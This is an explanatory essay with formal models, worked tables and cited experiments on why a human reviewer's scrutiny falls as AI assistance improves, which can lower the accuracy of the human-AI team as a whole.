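# Why team accuracy can fall as AI assistance becomes more accurate

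## The claim and the choice behind it

In many kinds of work, an AI system now produces a first answer and a person, the reviewer, decides whether to accept it. For example, a programmer approves code that an AI agent wrote, or a recruiter screens applicants using an algorithm's recommendations. The reviewer must also decide how closely to check the AI's work. Economists and management researchers have worked out that when the AI improves, the reviewer has less reason to check closely, so the final decisions can be worse than they were with a less accurate AI.

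In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua ran a field experiment with 181 recruiters in the early 2020s. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. The screen showed the candidate's name, buttons that opened sections of the CV and, in most groups, an AI's advice on whether to interview. Recruiters could open every section, or open none and follow the AI. They had one paid hour for all the applications, about 80 seconds each, and earned a bonus of up to $20 that grew with their accuracy. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others had one that was right about 75% of the time, and they were told their AI's accuracy in their instructions.

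The claim is that when the AI becomes more accurate, the recruiter responds with less scrutiny, and the two together may end up less accurate than before. Nobody who has modelled the problem thinks this must happen, so the question is when it does.

This question concerns a growing share of office work. On 16 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their AI agents produce. That is the time needed "to simply read" the output (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*), and checking usually takes longer than reading. Few employers have rebuilt their workflows around AI as much as Anthropic has, so the figure doesn't represent the average office. But Anthropic's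 employees plainly cannot check everything, so somebody has to decide what to check closely.

### Two factors

*AI accuracy* is the share of cases the AI gets right when nobody checks it. The *AI error rate*, $p$, is one minus AI accuracy. It is also the prevalence of errors among the outputs a reviewer sees. *Scrutiny*, or *effort*, $e$, is the time and attention she spends checking one output. The *detection function*, $q(e)$, is the probability that she catches an error if the output contains one, and it rises with effort. The *miss rate*, $1 - q(e)$, is the probability that she misses such an error.

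A final decision is wrong when the AI made an error and the reviewer missed it. So

$$\text{team error} = p \times (1 - q(e)),$$

and *team accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are right after the reviewer has checked, is one minus team error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same product, with different letters, for the rate at which defects escape from AI-assisted work.

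The formula assumes that the reviewer correctly fixes every error she catches and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Real recruiters break the second assumption whenever they overrule good advice. Accounting for this would add a second term, the AI's accuracy times the rate at which the reviewer makes correct answers wrong. That would weaken the claim somewhat, since a reviewer who checks less also overrules fewer correct answers. The simple product is still the right place to start because it isolates the question in dispute, which is whether a better AI lowers the first factor by more than a less attentive reviewer raises the second, in proportional terms.

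"Faster" here means proportionally faster. Moving from the 75% AI to the 85% AI cuts $p$ from 25% to 15%, which is three fifths of its earlier value. Team error then stays the same only if the miss rate rises to five thirds of its earlier value. A recruiter who missed 20% of the first AI's errors would have to miss a third of the second's. If she misses more than a third, the team makes more errors with the better AI.

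Team error can never exceed the AI's own error rate, $p$, because a reviewer who approves everything unread still gets the AI's accuracy. In the example, the old team made errors on 5% of applications (25% times 20%). With a new AI whose error rate is 4%, the team would do better than that even if the recruiter read nothing. The reversal can therefore happen only if the new AI, on its own, is more accurate than the old AI but less accurate than the old AI and its reviewer together. If the reviewer added little to the old AI's accuracy, team accuracy can fall only slightly.

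### Why a better AI cannot hurt the reviewer

To predict what the recruiter does, one needs to know what checking costs her and what it gets her. *Effort cost*, $c(e)$, covers time, attention and the other work she could have been doing. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of teams with a backlog, adds the delay that each extra minute of review imposes on the tasks waiting behind it. The *reviewer's stake*, $R$, is what she personally loses when an error slips through: part of a bonus, say, or a client's goodwill. Her expected cost per case is then

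$$R \times p \times (1 - q(e)) + c(e),$$

and she picks the effort that makes it smallest. The direction of the response is intuitive. In *Queue & AI*, for instance, review effort rises with the perceived risk of an error and with the cost of letting one escape, and falls as the reviewer's time gets dearer.

The claim should seem surprising. Suppose the recruiter's AI improves overnight. If she kept checking exactly as she did yesterday, she would spend the same effort and fewer errors would reach her, so fewer would get past her. She would be better off than yesterday, or equally well off if she was already catching every error. She would check differently only if that were at least as good for her. A better AI therefore cannot make a rational, correctly informed reviewer worse off by her own standards.

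The argument is sound, given that she knows the new error rate, her stake has not changed, and a minute of checking is as likely to catch an error as it was before. But she can be better off by her own standards without the team being more accurate, because her payoff includes the effort she saves, which team accuracy leaves out.

An example with invented numbers shows how the gap opens. Suppose that for each application, the recruiter can follow the AI without looking at the CV, skim the CV for 30 seconds and catch 60% of the AI's errors, or read it for 60 seconds and catch 80%. Suppose also that each missed error is as bad for her as losing 800 seconds of work. Her total loss is then the expected loss from missed errors plus the seconds she spends checking.

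| Scrutiny | Errors caught | Team error with the 75% AI | Her cost with the 75% AI | Team error with the 85% AI | Her cost with the 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25% | 200 s | 15% | 120 s |
| Skim (30 s) | 60% | 10% | 110 s | 6% | **78 s** |
| Read (60 s) | 80% | 5% | **100 s** | 3% | 84 s |

With the 75% AI, reading gives her the lowest loss, and the team makes errors on 5% of applications. With the 85% AI, reading would reduce team error to 3% and her loss to 84 seconds per application, but skimming would reduce her loss to 78 seconds. She therefore skims, and team error rises to 6%. The team is now one percentage point less accurate, although the AI is ten points more accurate. The recruiter made no mistake in either choice, and her loss is 22 seconds per application lower than it was with the 75% AI.

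Economists would call this a difference between gross and net value. *Gross value* is the quality of the final decision, and *net value* is that quality minus the reviewer's effort. In the table, gross value falls while net value rises, and only net value comes with a guarantee.

The example is also fragile, because accuracy falls only for some values of her stake. If her stake rises to 1,200 seconds, she reads with either AI, and the better AI cuts team error from 5% to 3%. If it falls to 500, she skims with either AI, and team error drops from 10% to 6%. Accuracy fell in the original case because the better AI led her to switch from reading to skimming. A real reviewer can usually adjust her scrutiny more finely, and whether the claim still holds with finer adjustments depends on the shapes of $q(e)$ and $c(e)$.

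If the 800 seconds are all that anyone loses from a wrong decision, lower team accuracy is hard to object to, because the 30 seconds saved on each application are worth more than the extra errors. But the reviewer usually has less at stake than the institution. If a wrong decision loses the employer more than 3,000 seconds (50 minutes) of work in total, as a single pointless interview could, the extra errors outweigh the time saved. The better AI then leaves the employer worse off overall, although the recruiter still prefers it.

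Lijo makes the same point with two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief. One checks it against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes but leaves both wrong figures in the brief, and the consequences may well fall on someone else. This makes the choice of how closely to check a draft an organisational problem rather than the reviewer's private business.

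### Skill loss and misplaced trust

Two other mechanisms can make a team worse as its AI gets better, and people often confuse them with this one. The first is that skill can fade through disuse, so people catch fewer errors in the same amount of checking time. Anthropic has reported that some of its employees worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and critique code. The second is that people can trust machines irrationally, believing that the AI errs less often than it does and so checking less than is in their own interest.

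In the notation above, skill loss lowers the detection function $q$, and misplaced trust means the reviewer believes a wrong value of $p$. The recruiter in the table has neither problem. She reads CVs as well as she ever did and knows the true error rate, but she has moved to a lower $e$. This is the baseline case, and in a way it is more troubling, because training and honest statistics, the obvious remedies for the other two mechanisms, would not help here.

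The three are hard to tell apart in the field. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their first tenth of reviews and their last. The researchers consider a rational explanation, that reviewers had learned the code was good, and a reflexive one, that they had stopped paying attention out of habit. They lean towards habit because, they argue, rational reviewers would have approved more code while inspecting it just as deeply.

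That inference looks wrong when checking takes effort. A reviewer who correctly learns that errors have become rarer will approve more and inspect less, which is the pattern in the data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in effort may be rational and that they did not directly measure whether the code improved. Without that measure, the drop in scrutiny could be rational or not. This is a good reason to value studies in which the experimenter sets the AI's accuracy and tells the reviewers what it is, as Dell'Acqua did.

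### Where the idea came from

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) brought the argument into economics in January 2020 with *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which takes an established model of authority inside firms and replaces one of the two decision-makers with an AI. In their version, the human puts in less effort as the AI improves, so an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have had. The paper appeared the same year in a journal of the American Economic Association, and that July Miller (2020) told a business audience that improving an AI can hurt a firm if people then put in less effort.

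The idea entered management research in 2022 with Dell'Acqua, who added a model of an individual decision-maker and then the experiment, in which recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI judged applications less accurately than those with the 75%-accurate AI. He concludes that getting the most out of people and AI together may require a lower-quality AI. Later accounts soften this conclusion. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, says the lesson is to design tools that keep people alert, and that he does not recommend simply deploying worse models.

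Scrutiny works differently in the two founding models. In Athey and colleagues' model, the human can choose any amount of effort, and each additional unit is more burdensome than the last. In Dell'Acqua's, the decision-maker must either make a fixed effort and get the case right for certain, or make no effort and follow the machine.

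## The basic model: how much checking is worth doing, and when team accuracy falls

Suppose the recruiter is no longer limited to ignoring, skimming or reading a CV, and can choose any amount of effort $e$. As before, she picks the $e$ that minimises her expected cost per case,

$$R\,p\,(1 - q(e)) + c(e).$$

Depending on the shapes of $q$ and $c$, a better AI can then make the team less accurate, make it more accurate, or, in one case that several researchers have studied, leave its accuracy unchanged.

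### When to stop checking

Suppose she has already spent effort $e$ on an output and wonders whether to go on. A little more effort costs her $c'(e)$ per unit, where the prime marks the slope of the curve, that is, the cost of the next unit rather than of all the units so far. Going on helps only if the output contains an error, which has probability $p$, and only if the extra effort reveals an error she would otherwise miss. The slope $q'(e)$ measures how much each extra unit adds to her chance of catching an error, and each catch saves her $R$. She should continue while the expected saving exceeds the cost, and stop when the two are equal:

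$$R\,p\,q'(e) = c'(e).$$

Economists call this the first-order condition. It identifies a single best effort if $q$ is concave (each extra minute adds no more to her chance of catching an error than the minute before), $c$ is convex (each extra minute is at least as burdensome as the last), and at least one of them is strictly so. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) makes both assumptions about people paid to check AI-generated labels. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also makes both, arguing that a checker starts with the conspicuous mistakes and must later recompute results or consult a specialist. The assumptions exclude a fixed burden, such as the trouble of opening a file, which can make effort jump to zero instead of falling gradually.

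Sometimes even the first moment of checking isn't worth it. At $e = 0$ the expected saving is $R\,p\,q'(0)$ per unit of effort and the cost is $c'(0)$, so she checks only if the AI's error rate is above

$$p_0 = \frac{c'(0)}{R\,q'(0)}.$$

This is the *scrutiny threshold*. Suppose the recruiter catches 3% of the AI's errors in the first second she spends on a CV, and a missed error is as bad for her as losing 800 seconds, as before. The threshold is then an AI error rate of $1/(800 \times 0.03)$, about 4.2%. Once the AI is right more than 95.8% of the time, she does best not to open the CV. Team accuracy then equals AI accuracy and rises with it, so any decline must end by the time the AI reaches the threshold.

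The error rate and the stake enter the condition only as a product, $R\,p$, so halving the AI's error rate has the same effect on her effort as halving her stake. To keep her checking as hard as before, the stake would have to double every time the error rate halved, which is why Yin and colleagues find that rewarding reviewers for accuracy becomes so expensive when the AI is accurate.

Scrutiny never rises when errors become rarer, whether the curves are concave or convex. Lijo proves this for any detection function, in a model that weighs the benefit of checking against the time it takes. If an extra minute of checking is worthwhile when errors are rare, it is worth at least as much when they are common, so she would already have spent it with the worse AI.

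A higher stake and a higher AI error rate thus have the same effect on her effort, but different effects on team error. If her stake rises while the AI stays the same, she checks harder and fewer errors get through. If checking becomes harder for her, she does less of it and more errors get through. Only a change in the AI's error rate moves the two factors of team error in opposite directions.

Greater skill at checking can raise or lower the effort a reviewer puts in. A reviewer who finds errors faster gets more out of each minute, which is a reason to spend more minutes, but she also needs fewer of them. For one detection function, Huang and colleagues find that effort first rises with checking skill and then falls. In an example of Lijo's, faster checking lengthens the work when the AI's error rate is just above the threshold and shortens it once the error rate is about 2.8 times the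 threshold. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), effort never rises with skill, but the skill in that model is skill at the task itself, which adds to the AI's contribution and replaces effort just as the AI does.

### A worked example

Let $q(e) = e$, so that effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of the AI's errors that she catches. Let $c(e) = k e^2/2$, so that $c'(e) = k e$. The first bit of checking is then barely tiresome, and each further bit is more so. The first-order condition becomes $R\,p = k\,e$, which gives $e = p R/k$, up to a maximum of 1. Take $k/R = 0.2$.

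| AI accuracy | Effort (share of errors caught) | Team accuracy | Reviewer's total cost, as a share of her stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 85% | 0.75 | 96.25% | 9.4% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 95% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 96.25% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 99.05% | 1.0% |

With the 80% AI, the reviewer catches every error. Replacing it with a 90% AI makes the team five points less accurate. The team is as accurate with a 95% AI as with an 85% AI, and slightly less accurate with a 99% AI than with the 80% AI. The reviewer's own loss still falls in every row, as it must if she knows the AI's error rate and chooses well.

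Writing $a$ for $k/R$ gives the general pattern. Effort is $p/a$, and

$$\text{team error} = p - \frac{p^2}{a}.$$

The first term is the AI's errors and the second is the errors she catches. As $p$ falls, the second term shrinks with the square of $p$, because the AI makes fewer errors and she catches a smaller share of them. Team error is zero when $p = a$, where she catches every error, and peaks at $a/4$ when $p = a/2$, where she catches half. Team accuracy falls only while the AI's error rate drops from $a$ to $a/2$. Below $a/2$ it rises again, but it returns to 100% only if the AI becomes perfect.

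Doubling the effort cost doubles $a$, which makes the dip in team accuracy twice as deep and moves it to a lower level of AI accuracy. With $a = 0.4$, team accuracy falls from 100% to 90% as AI accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Raising the stake lowers $a$, so the dip is shallower and occurs at a higher level of AI accuracy. With $a = 0.02$, team accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.5% as AI accuracy rises from 98% to 99%. As AI systems improve, team accuracy therefore dips earlier in jobs where the reviewer has less at stake.

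When the stake is ten times as high, the dip is one tenth as deep, but each missed error is ten times as bad for her. The expected loss from missed errors at the bottom of the dip is therefore $R \times a/4 = k/4$, whatever the stake.

If $a$ is 2 or more, there is no dip. The reviewer would catch at most half of the errors even if the AI were always wrong, so checking less can't let many more errors through.

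### A test for other curves

The example has convenient curves, and others need a more general test. It uses the share of the *remaining* errors that the next unit of effort would remove:

$$h(e) = \frac{q'(e)}{1 - q(e)}.$$

For instance, if she has caught 60% of the errors and would catch another 10% of the total in the next minute, she would be catching a quarter of the remaining errors.

The first-order condition can be rearranged to $p = c'(e)/(R\,q'(e))$. Substituting this into team error, $p\,(1 - q(e))$, gives

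$$\text{team error} = \frac{c'(e)}{R\,h(e)}.$$

The reviewer stops checking when too few errors remain to justify another minute. If her time is not very valuable and a minute of checking would remove a large share of the remaining errors, she continues until hardly any are left. She stops earlier if her time is more valuable or a minute would remove a smaller share.

The AI's error rate no longer appears on the right-hand side, so it affects team error only through her effort. A better AI lowers her effort, and team error changes with the ratio $c'/h$. So as long as she is doing some checking and can still vary it, *a better AI lowers team accuracy exactly when $c'/h$ is decreasing in $e$ at the effort she chooses*. This condition holds when marginal cost grows by a smaller percentage than $h$ as effort rises.

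In the worked example, $c'(e) = k e$ and $h(e) = 1/(1 - e)$, so the ratio is $k e (1 - e)$. As $e$ increases, the ratio rises until $e = 0.5$ and then falls. A better AI should therefore hurt the team while her effort drops from 1 to 0.5 and help it as her effort drops further, as in the table.

### When every gain is offset

In one case the ratio never changes. Suppose that each second of checking removes the same share of the remaining errors, $b$, however long she has already looked. The detection function is then $q(e) = 1 - \exp(-b e)$, and $h(e) = b$ at every level of effort. Suppose also that each second costs the same amount, $c$, so that total effort cost is $c\,e$. Then

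$$\text{team error} = \frac{c}{R\,b}$$

for as long as she checks at all. This is also the scrutiny threshold $p_0$. Every improvement in the AI is offset by lower scrutiny, until the AI's own error rate falls to the threshold and she stops checking.

The recruiter's earlier numbers come close to this case. With $b = 0.03$ per second, 30 seconds with a CV catch 59% of the errors and 60 seconds catch 83%, against 60% and 80% in the earlier table. Her best effort is

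$$e = \frac{1}{b} \ln \frac{R\,b\,p}{c}.$$

With a stake of 800 seconds, she spends about 60 seconds on each application with the 75% AI, 43 with the 85% AI, 29 with a 90% AI and 6 with a 95% AI. Team error is 4.2% in all four cases. The one-point fall in the earlier table therefore came entirely from limiting her to either skimming or reading, with nothing in between.

The better AI does save her time. Each halving of its error rate cuts her checking time by 23 seconds, until she does no checking at all.

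Lijo and *Queue & AI* derive this result separately, with the same logarithm and the same threshold. Lijo traces the mathematics to Koopman, a theorist of naval search, who worked out how to divide a search among several places where a target might be. The best plan is to search only the places where the target is likely enough to be, until each has the same remaining chance of containing it.

In this case, the formula implies that team error halves if the stake doubles, the cost of a second of checking halves, or the speed of detection doubles. Lijo predicts, but has not tested, that making outputs easier to verify with sources, tests or a list of changes will reduce errors, while gains in AI accuracy alone will mainly save time.

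The exact balance depends on the reviewer deciding in advance how long to look. Lijo also considers a reviewer who stops as soon as she finds an error. With a threshold of 0.85%, the final error rate is then 0.60% when the AI errs 30% of the time, 0.77% when it errs 10% of the time and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time, so a better AI makes the team very slightly worse. This is because 0.85% of the outputs in which she finds no error still contain one, however accurate the AI is. With a worse AI, she finds and fixes more errors, so there are fewer outputs in which she finds none.

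### Which way the balance tips

Since the flat case is a borderline, small changes to either curve tip it one way or the other. If each second is more tiring than the last, $c'$ rises with effort while $h$ stays constant, and a better AI raises team accuracy. If $h$ rises with effort and the cost of a second is constant, a better AI lowers it. The test sorts five combinations, all with concave detection and costs that are linear or convex:

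| Detection function $q(e)$ | Effort cost | $c'/h$ | What a better AI does to team accuracy while she is checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - 1/(1 + b e)$ | $c\,e$ | $c(1 + b e)/b$ | Raises it |
| $1 - \exp(-b e)$ | $k e^2/2$ | $k e/b$ | Raises it |
| $1 - \exp(-b e)$ | $c\,e$ | $c/b$ | Leaves it unchanged |
| $e$ | $k e^2/2$ | $k e(1 - e)$ | Lowers it while $e$ is above ½, then raises it |
| $1 - (1 - e)^2$ | $c\,e$ | $c(1 - e)/2$ | Lowers it until she stops checking |

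The last row applies to real work more often than its formula might suggest. Suppose a report repeats the same wrong figure in two unrelated places, and the reviewer reads a share $e$ of the text. She misses the error only if both places are in the part she didn't read, which has probability $(1 - e)^2$. If $c/R = 0.1$, she reads three quarters of the text when the AI is 80% accurate, half when it is 90% accurate, and nothing when it is 95% accurate. Team error therefore doubles each time the AI's error rate halves, from 1.25% to 2.5% to 5%. The AI would have to be 98.75% accurate by itself before the team was as accurate as it had been with the 80% accurate AI.

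In the first row, by contrast, team error is proportional to the square root of the AI's error rate, so cutting the AI's error rate by three quarters halves the team's error rate.

The shape of $h$ therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on how the reviewer checks. When she works through a finite list, such as every figure in a table, each item she checks leaves fewer places where an error could be. Checking the last few items catches any error that remains, so $h$ rises steeply. When she looks over a long piece of code for anything odd, she may go over the same ground twice without noticing a mistake, and $h$ is closer to constant. If some errors are much easier to spot than others, she finds the easy ones first and $h$ falls. A decline in team accuracy is therefore most plausible where checking is methodical and nearly complete, which is also where people would normally feel safest.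 The first-order condition alone doesn't determine how $h$ behaves in a particular job, so that has to be found empirically.

### Two published versions of the model

Yin and colleagues use almost the same set-up as the one here, with an identical formula for final accuracy. If the reward for each correct answer is fixed and the person is indifferent to risk, their condition for the best effort is the first-order condition above. They also use the curves of the worked example, with $k = 1$, as an illustration. But they ask how much an employer must pay to keep effort up, and don't work out what happens to accuracy when pay stays the same.

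Their assumptions imply that team accuracy must fall over some range as the AI improves, provided the stake is high enough for the reviewer to make full effort when the AI is poor. One of these assumptions is that full effort catches every error, so the team makes no errors at first. Once the AI improves enough for her to ease off, some errors get through. This holds for any curves that satisfy their assumptions, but it depends heavily on the assumption that a person can catch every error, and few reviewers would claim they can.

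In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker first chooses whether to do the task by hand, hand it to the AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself, at full cost, and may get it wrong. They use either the exponential detection function or the one in the first row of the table, with linear or convex costs. By the test above, none of these combinations makes accuracy fall while the worker keeps checking the AI's output.

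They nevertheless find that a better AI can leave the institution worse off, as measured by a payoff that depends on the quality of the work and, in part, on the worker's effort. The loss comes from workers who do the task efficiently by hand but are poor at checking. In their numerical example, a worker is right 75% of the time by hand and the AI is right 65% of the time. Raising the AI's accuracy to 70% makes it worthwhile for some of these workers to hand the task over unchecked, and their accuracy drops from 75% to 70%. These workers switch suddenly, whereas the reviewer in the worked example eases off gradually. In both models, a better AI can do harm even when the worker is rational, but the harm comes from poor checkers in Huang and colleagues' model, while in the worked example it comes from a reviewer who had been catching nearly everything.

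### Relaxing the assumptions

The results so far depend heavily on three simplifications: the reviewer correctly fixes every error she detects, she never makes a correct output wrong, and all the outputs look alike to her before she starts checking.

In practice, some errors survive however hard she checks. *Queue & AI* allows for errors that review can't reveal, and in Huang and colleagues' model the worker may fail when she redoes the task. Either way, the surviving errors are a fixed share of the AI's errors, so they become rarer as the AI improves. In the borderline case with the recruiter, team accuracy stayed flat as the AI improved. If a fifth of the AI's errors survive any amount of checking, team error is instead 4.2% plus a fifth of the AI's error rate, and moving from the 75% AI to the 85% AI lowers it from 9.2% to 7.2%.

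The dip in the worked example shrinks for the same reason. If the reviewer correctly fixes four fifths of the errors she catches, team accuracy falls by 2.8 points at most instead of 5. If she fixes half or fewer, team accuracy doesn't fall at all.

That condition can fail on hard tasks. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with data on a clinician who read chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 conditions in only 44.7% of 38 cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI's two best candidate answers. On questions where the AI had low confidence, people who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. With reviewers like these, team accuracy doesn't dip in the worked example, mainly because they added little to begin with. Reviewers would presumably do better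 on easier questions.

In the same experiment, 77.0% of participants adopted the AI's suggestion when it was correct, so nearly a quarter overruled good advice. Suppose that in the worked example, checking with full effort would make 5% of the correct outputs wrong, and checking with half effort would make 2.5% wrong. The effect on the dip depends on whether the reviewer takes these errors into account. If she ignores them, she chooses the same level of checking as before, but easing off now also spoils fewer correct outputs. Team accuracy therefore falls by about 3.4 points instead of 5 when she stops checking fully.

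If she loses $R$ for a spoiled output as well as for a missed error, she has a second reason to check less when the AI improves, because more outputs are correct and could be spoiled. Her effort falls faster, and team accuracy falls by about 5.5 points. So the risk of spoiling outputs makes the decline smaller only when the reviewer is unaware of it or doesn't mind it.

*Queue & AI* drops the remaining assumption, that cases look alike. The reviewer first glances at each output and judges its risk from signs such as vague citations or missing calculations. She then applies the first-order condition to each output, using its own probability of error in place of $p$. She lets outputs below the threshold through unread and spends the most time on the riskiest.

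Knowing which outputs are more likely to be wrong can greatly reduce team error, even if the AI's accuracy doesn't change. In the worked example with an AI that is 90% accurate, team error is 5% when all outputs look alike. It falls to 1.8% if the person checking can see that half the outputs have an 18% chance of error and the other half a 2% chance, because she can focus her checking on the riskier half.

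Being able to tell risky outputs from safe ones also changes where team accuracy dips. Suppose the AI improves to 95% accuracy by halving both error rates, to 9% for risky outputs and 1% for safe ones. Team error then rises from 1.8% to 2.95%, because the reviewer used to check the risky outputs almost completely and now checks them only half as much. When the outputs looked alike, the same improvement lowered team error from 5% to 3.75%. With either AI, though, the team is still more accurate when the reviewer can tell the outputs apart.

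## When checking stops all at once

When a check can't be shortened, a slight improvement in the AI can lead a reviewer to stop checking entirely. A recruiter either calls a candidate's former employer or doesn't, and an analyst who reruns half a calculation has no result to compare. If reviewers can instead trim a few seconds from each check, they ease off gradually as the AI improves.

### A fixed price for inspection

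Suppose that inspecting an output costs the reviewer a fixed amount $C$ and reveals an error, if there is one, with probability $d$. Each inspection saves her $p\,d\,R$ on average, so she inspects only if that is at least $C$. Her scrutiny threshold is

$$p_0 = \frac{C}{d\,R}.$$

The outputs all look alike to her, so if one is worth inspecting, they all are. She therefore inspects all of them or none, rather than a random sample.

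Team error is $p(1 - d)$ while she inspects and $p$ once she stops, so it rises by $p_0 d$ at the threshold. She is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting at that point, so her expected loss from the errors an inspection would catch, $p_0 d R$, equals the effort of inspecting, $C$. The rise is therefore $C/R$, whatever the catch rate. More generally, when she is indifferent between two ways of working, team error differs between them by the difference in effort divided by her stake.

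Take $C/R = 0.04$ and $d = 0.8$, which puts the threshold at an AI error rate of 5%.

| AI accuracy | Does she inspect? | Team error | Her total loss, as a share of her stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 2% | 6% |
| 94% | Yes | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 95% | Indifferent | 1% if she does, 5% if she doesn't | 5% |
| 96% | No | 4% | 4% |
| 98% | No | 2% | 2% |
| 99% | No | 1% | 1% |

Her own loss falls steadily across the threshold, but team error jumps from 1% to 5%. The AI must reach 99% accuracy before team error returns to the 1% it was with the 95% accurate AI.

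When inspection is more thorough, team error jumps by the same amount once checking stops, but it takes longer to recover. To bring team error back to its level before the jump, the AI has to cut its own error rate from $p_0$ to $p_0(1 - d)$, a fivefold cut here. If inspection catches 95% of errors, team error jumps from 0.2% to 4.2%, and the AI must then cut its error rate twentyfold. If inspection catches only half, team error goes from 4% to 8%, and the AI need only halve its error rate.

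Lijo tested this kind of choice with AI reviewers. A Claude model checked one-page briefs containing nine figures from company filings, and it could look up one line of a filing at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it loses less time than checking none when the error rate per brief is above 27/600, or 4.5%. Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and counted its lookups.

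In 96% of 120 reviews, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At a stated error rate of 2%, the reviewer made no lookups in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, where the two options nearly tie, the reviewer made all nine in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, in every review.

The task didn't force that choice. In separate trials, a single lookup caught 32% of the errors that Lijo had planted, because the reviewer tended to look up the suspicious line. He estimates that one lookup would have beaten both checking everything and checking nothing, by under a minute per draft at 2% and by about four minutes at 5%. The reviewer seems to have compared the two options that were easiest to calculate. So checking can be all-or-nothing even where partial checking is possible and worthwhile, at least for an AI that does the arithmetic in its instructions. The experiment can't show the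 jump in team error, though, because the 2% condition contained no faulty drafts and the 5% condition contained one.

### When the first minutes find little

Checking can also stop abruptly even when the reviewer can choose how long to spend on each check. It is enough that she needs some background before she can recognise a mistake, so the early part of a check finds nothing. For example, someone reviewing a change to a program must first understand the code around it.

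Suppose the earlier recruiter, who has a stake of 800 seconds, spends the first 30 seconds working out what a candidate's foreign qualifications mean. The recruiter finds no errors in that time, then finds 3% of the remaining errors each second, as before.

With the 85% AI, her best check takes 73 seconds. Counting the errors she still misses, her loss is 106 seconds per application, compared with 120 if she approves everything unread. With a 90% AI, the best check would leave her with a loss of 93 seconds, compared with only 80 for approving everything unread, so she stops checking. She switches at an AI accuracy of 87.5%, where spending 67 seconds on a CV and spending none give her the same loss. Team error then rises from 4.2% to 12.5%. This 8.3-point rise is once again the effort she drops divided by her stake, $67/800$. The AI would have to be right 95.8% of the time to bring team error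 back to 4.2%.

Without those 30 seconds of background, team error would have stayed at 4.2% throughout, as in the earlier example, because checking would have eased off instead of collapsing.

Huang and colleagues find the same kind of jump when they drop the assumption that detection is concave. They try a detection function of $1 - \exp(-b e^2)$, which is nearly flat when effort is low, and separately an effort cost of $\sqrt{e}$, which makes the first bit of checking the most burdensome. In both cases a small amount of checking is never worthwhile, so the worker's effort jumps between zero and a substantial level.

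Economists know a more general version of this problem. Radner and Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (Chade and Schlee, 2002) extended the result to a wider class of decisions. Information has value only if it might change a decision. Suppose a reviewer would accept an output with a 5% chance of being wrong. A glance that moves her estimate to 4% or 6% won't change her decision, so it was a waste of time.

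The value of a first glance depends on what it can reveal. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far it moves a person's beliefs on average. If the person always gets the most useful information of a given amount, even the first small amount is worth something. If they get the least useful, the first small amount is worth nothing from almost any starting belief. So a first glance is useful if it has a small chance of revealing a definite error, but not if it can only shift the reviewer's suspicion slightly. This suggests that a reviewer who can go straight to the most likely mistake will cut back on checking gradually, while one who has to read background first will stop abruptly.

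### Dell'Acqua's model

In Dell'Acqua's model of a recruiter, each candidate is either good or bad, and a share $g$ are good. The AI gives each candidate a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and its precision is $m$. Good candidates' scores have the density $m s^{m-1}$, and bad candidates' scores have the mirror image, $m(1 - s)^{m-1}$. At $m = 1$ the scores carry no information about who is good. As $m$ grows, good candidates' scores concentrate near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0, and in the limit the scores are perfectly informative.

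After seeing the score, the recruiter updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{good} \mid s) = \frac{g\,s^{m-1}}{g\,s^{m-1} + (1 - g)(1 - s)^{m-1}}.$$

A right decision is worth 1 to her. She can make an effort, which guarantees a right decision but lowers her payoff by $C$ (less than one half), or she can choose the likelier answer, which is wrong with probability $P$ or $1 - P$, whichever is smaller. She therefore makes the effort only when $P$ lies between $C$ and $1 - C$. This is the fixed-price inspection with a perfect catch rate, except that each case has its own probability of error.

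A more precise AI pushes the recruiter's beliefs towards 0 or 1, so fewer cases fall in the range where she makes an effort. Dell'Acqua proves that a more precise AI can make joint decisions less precise (Theorem 1) by looking at the two extremes. The recruiter is always right with a useless AI, because she examines every candidate, and with a perfect AI, because she examines nobody and follows its correct scores. With any AI in between, some scores are extreme enough that she follows the AI without examining the candidate, and some of those decisions are wrong. Accuracy must therefore fall at some point as the AI improves, and rise again later.

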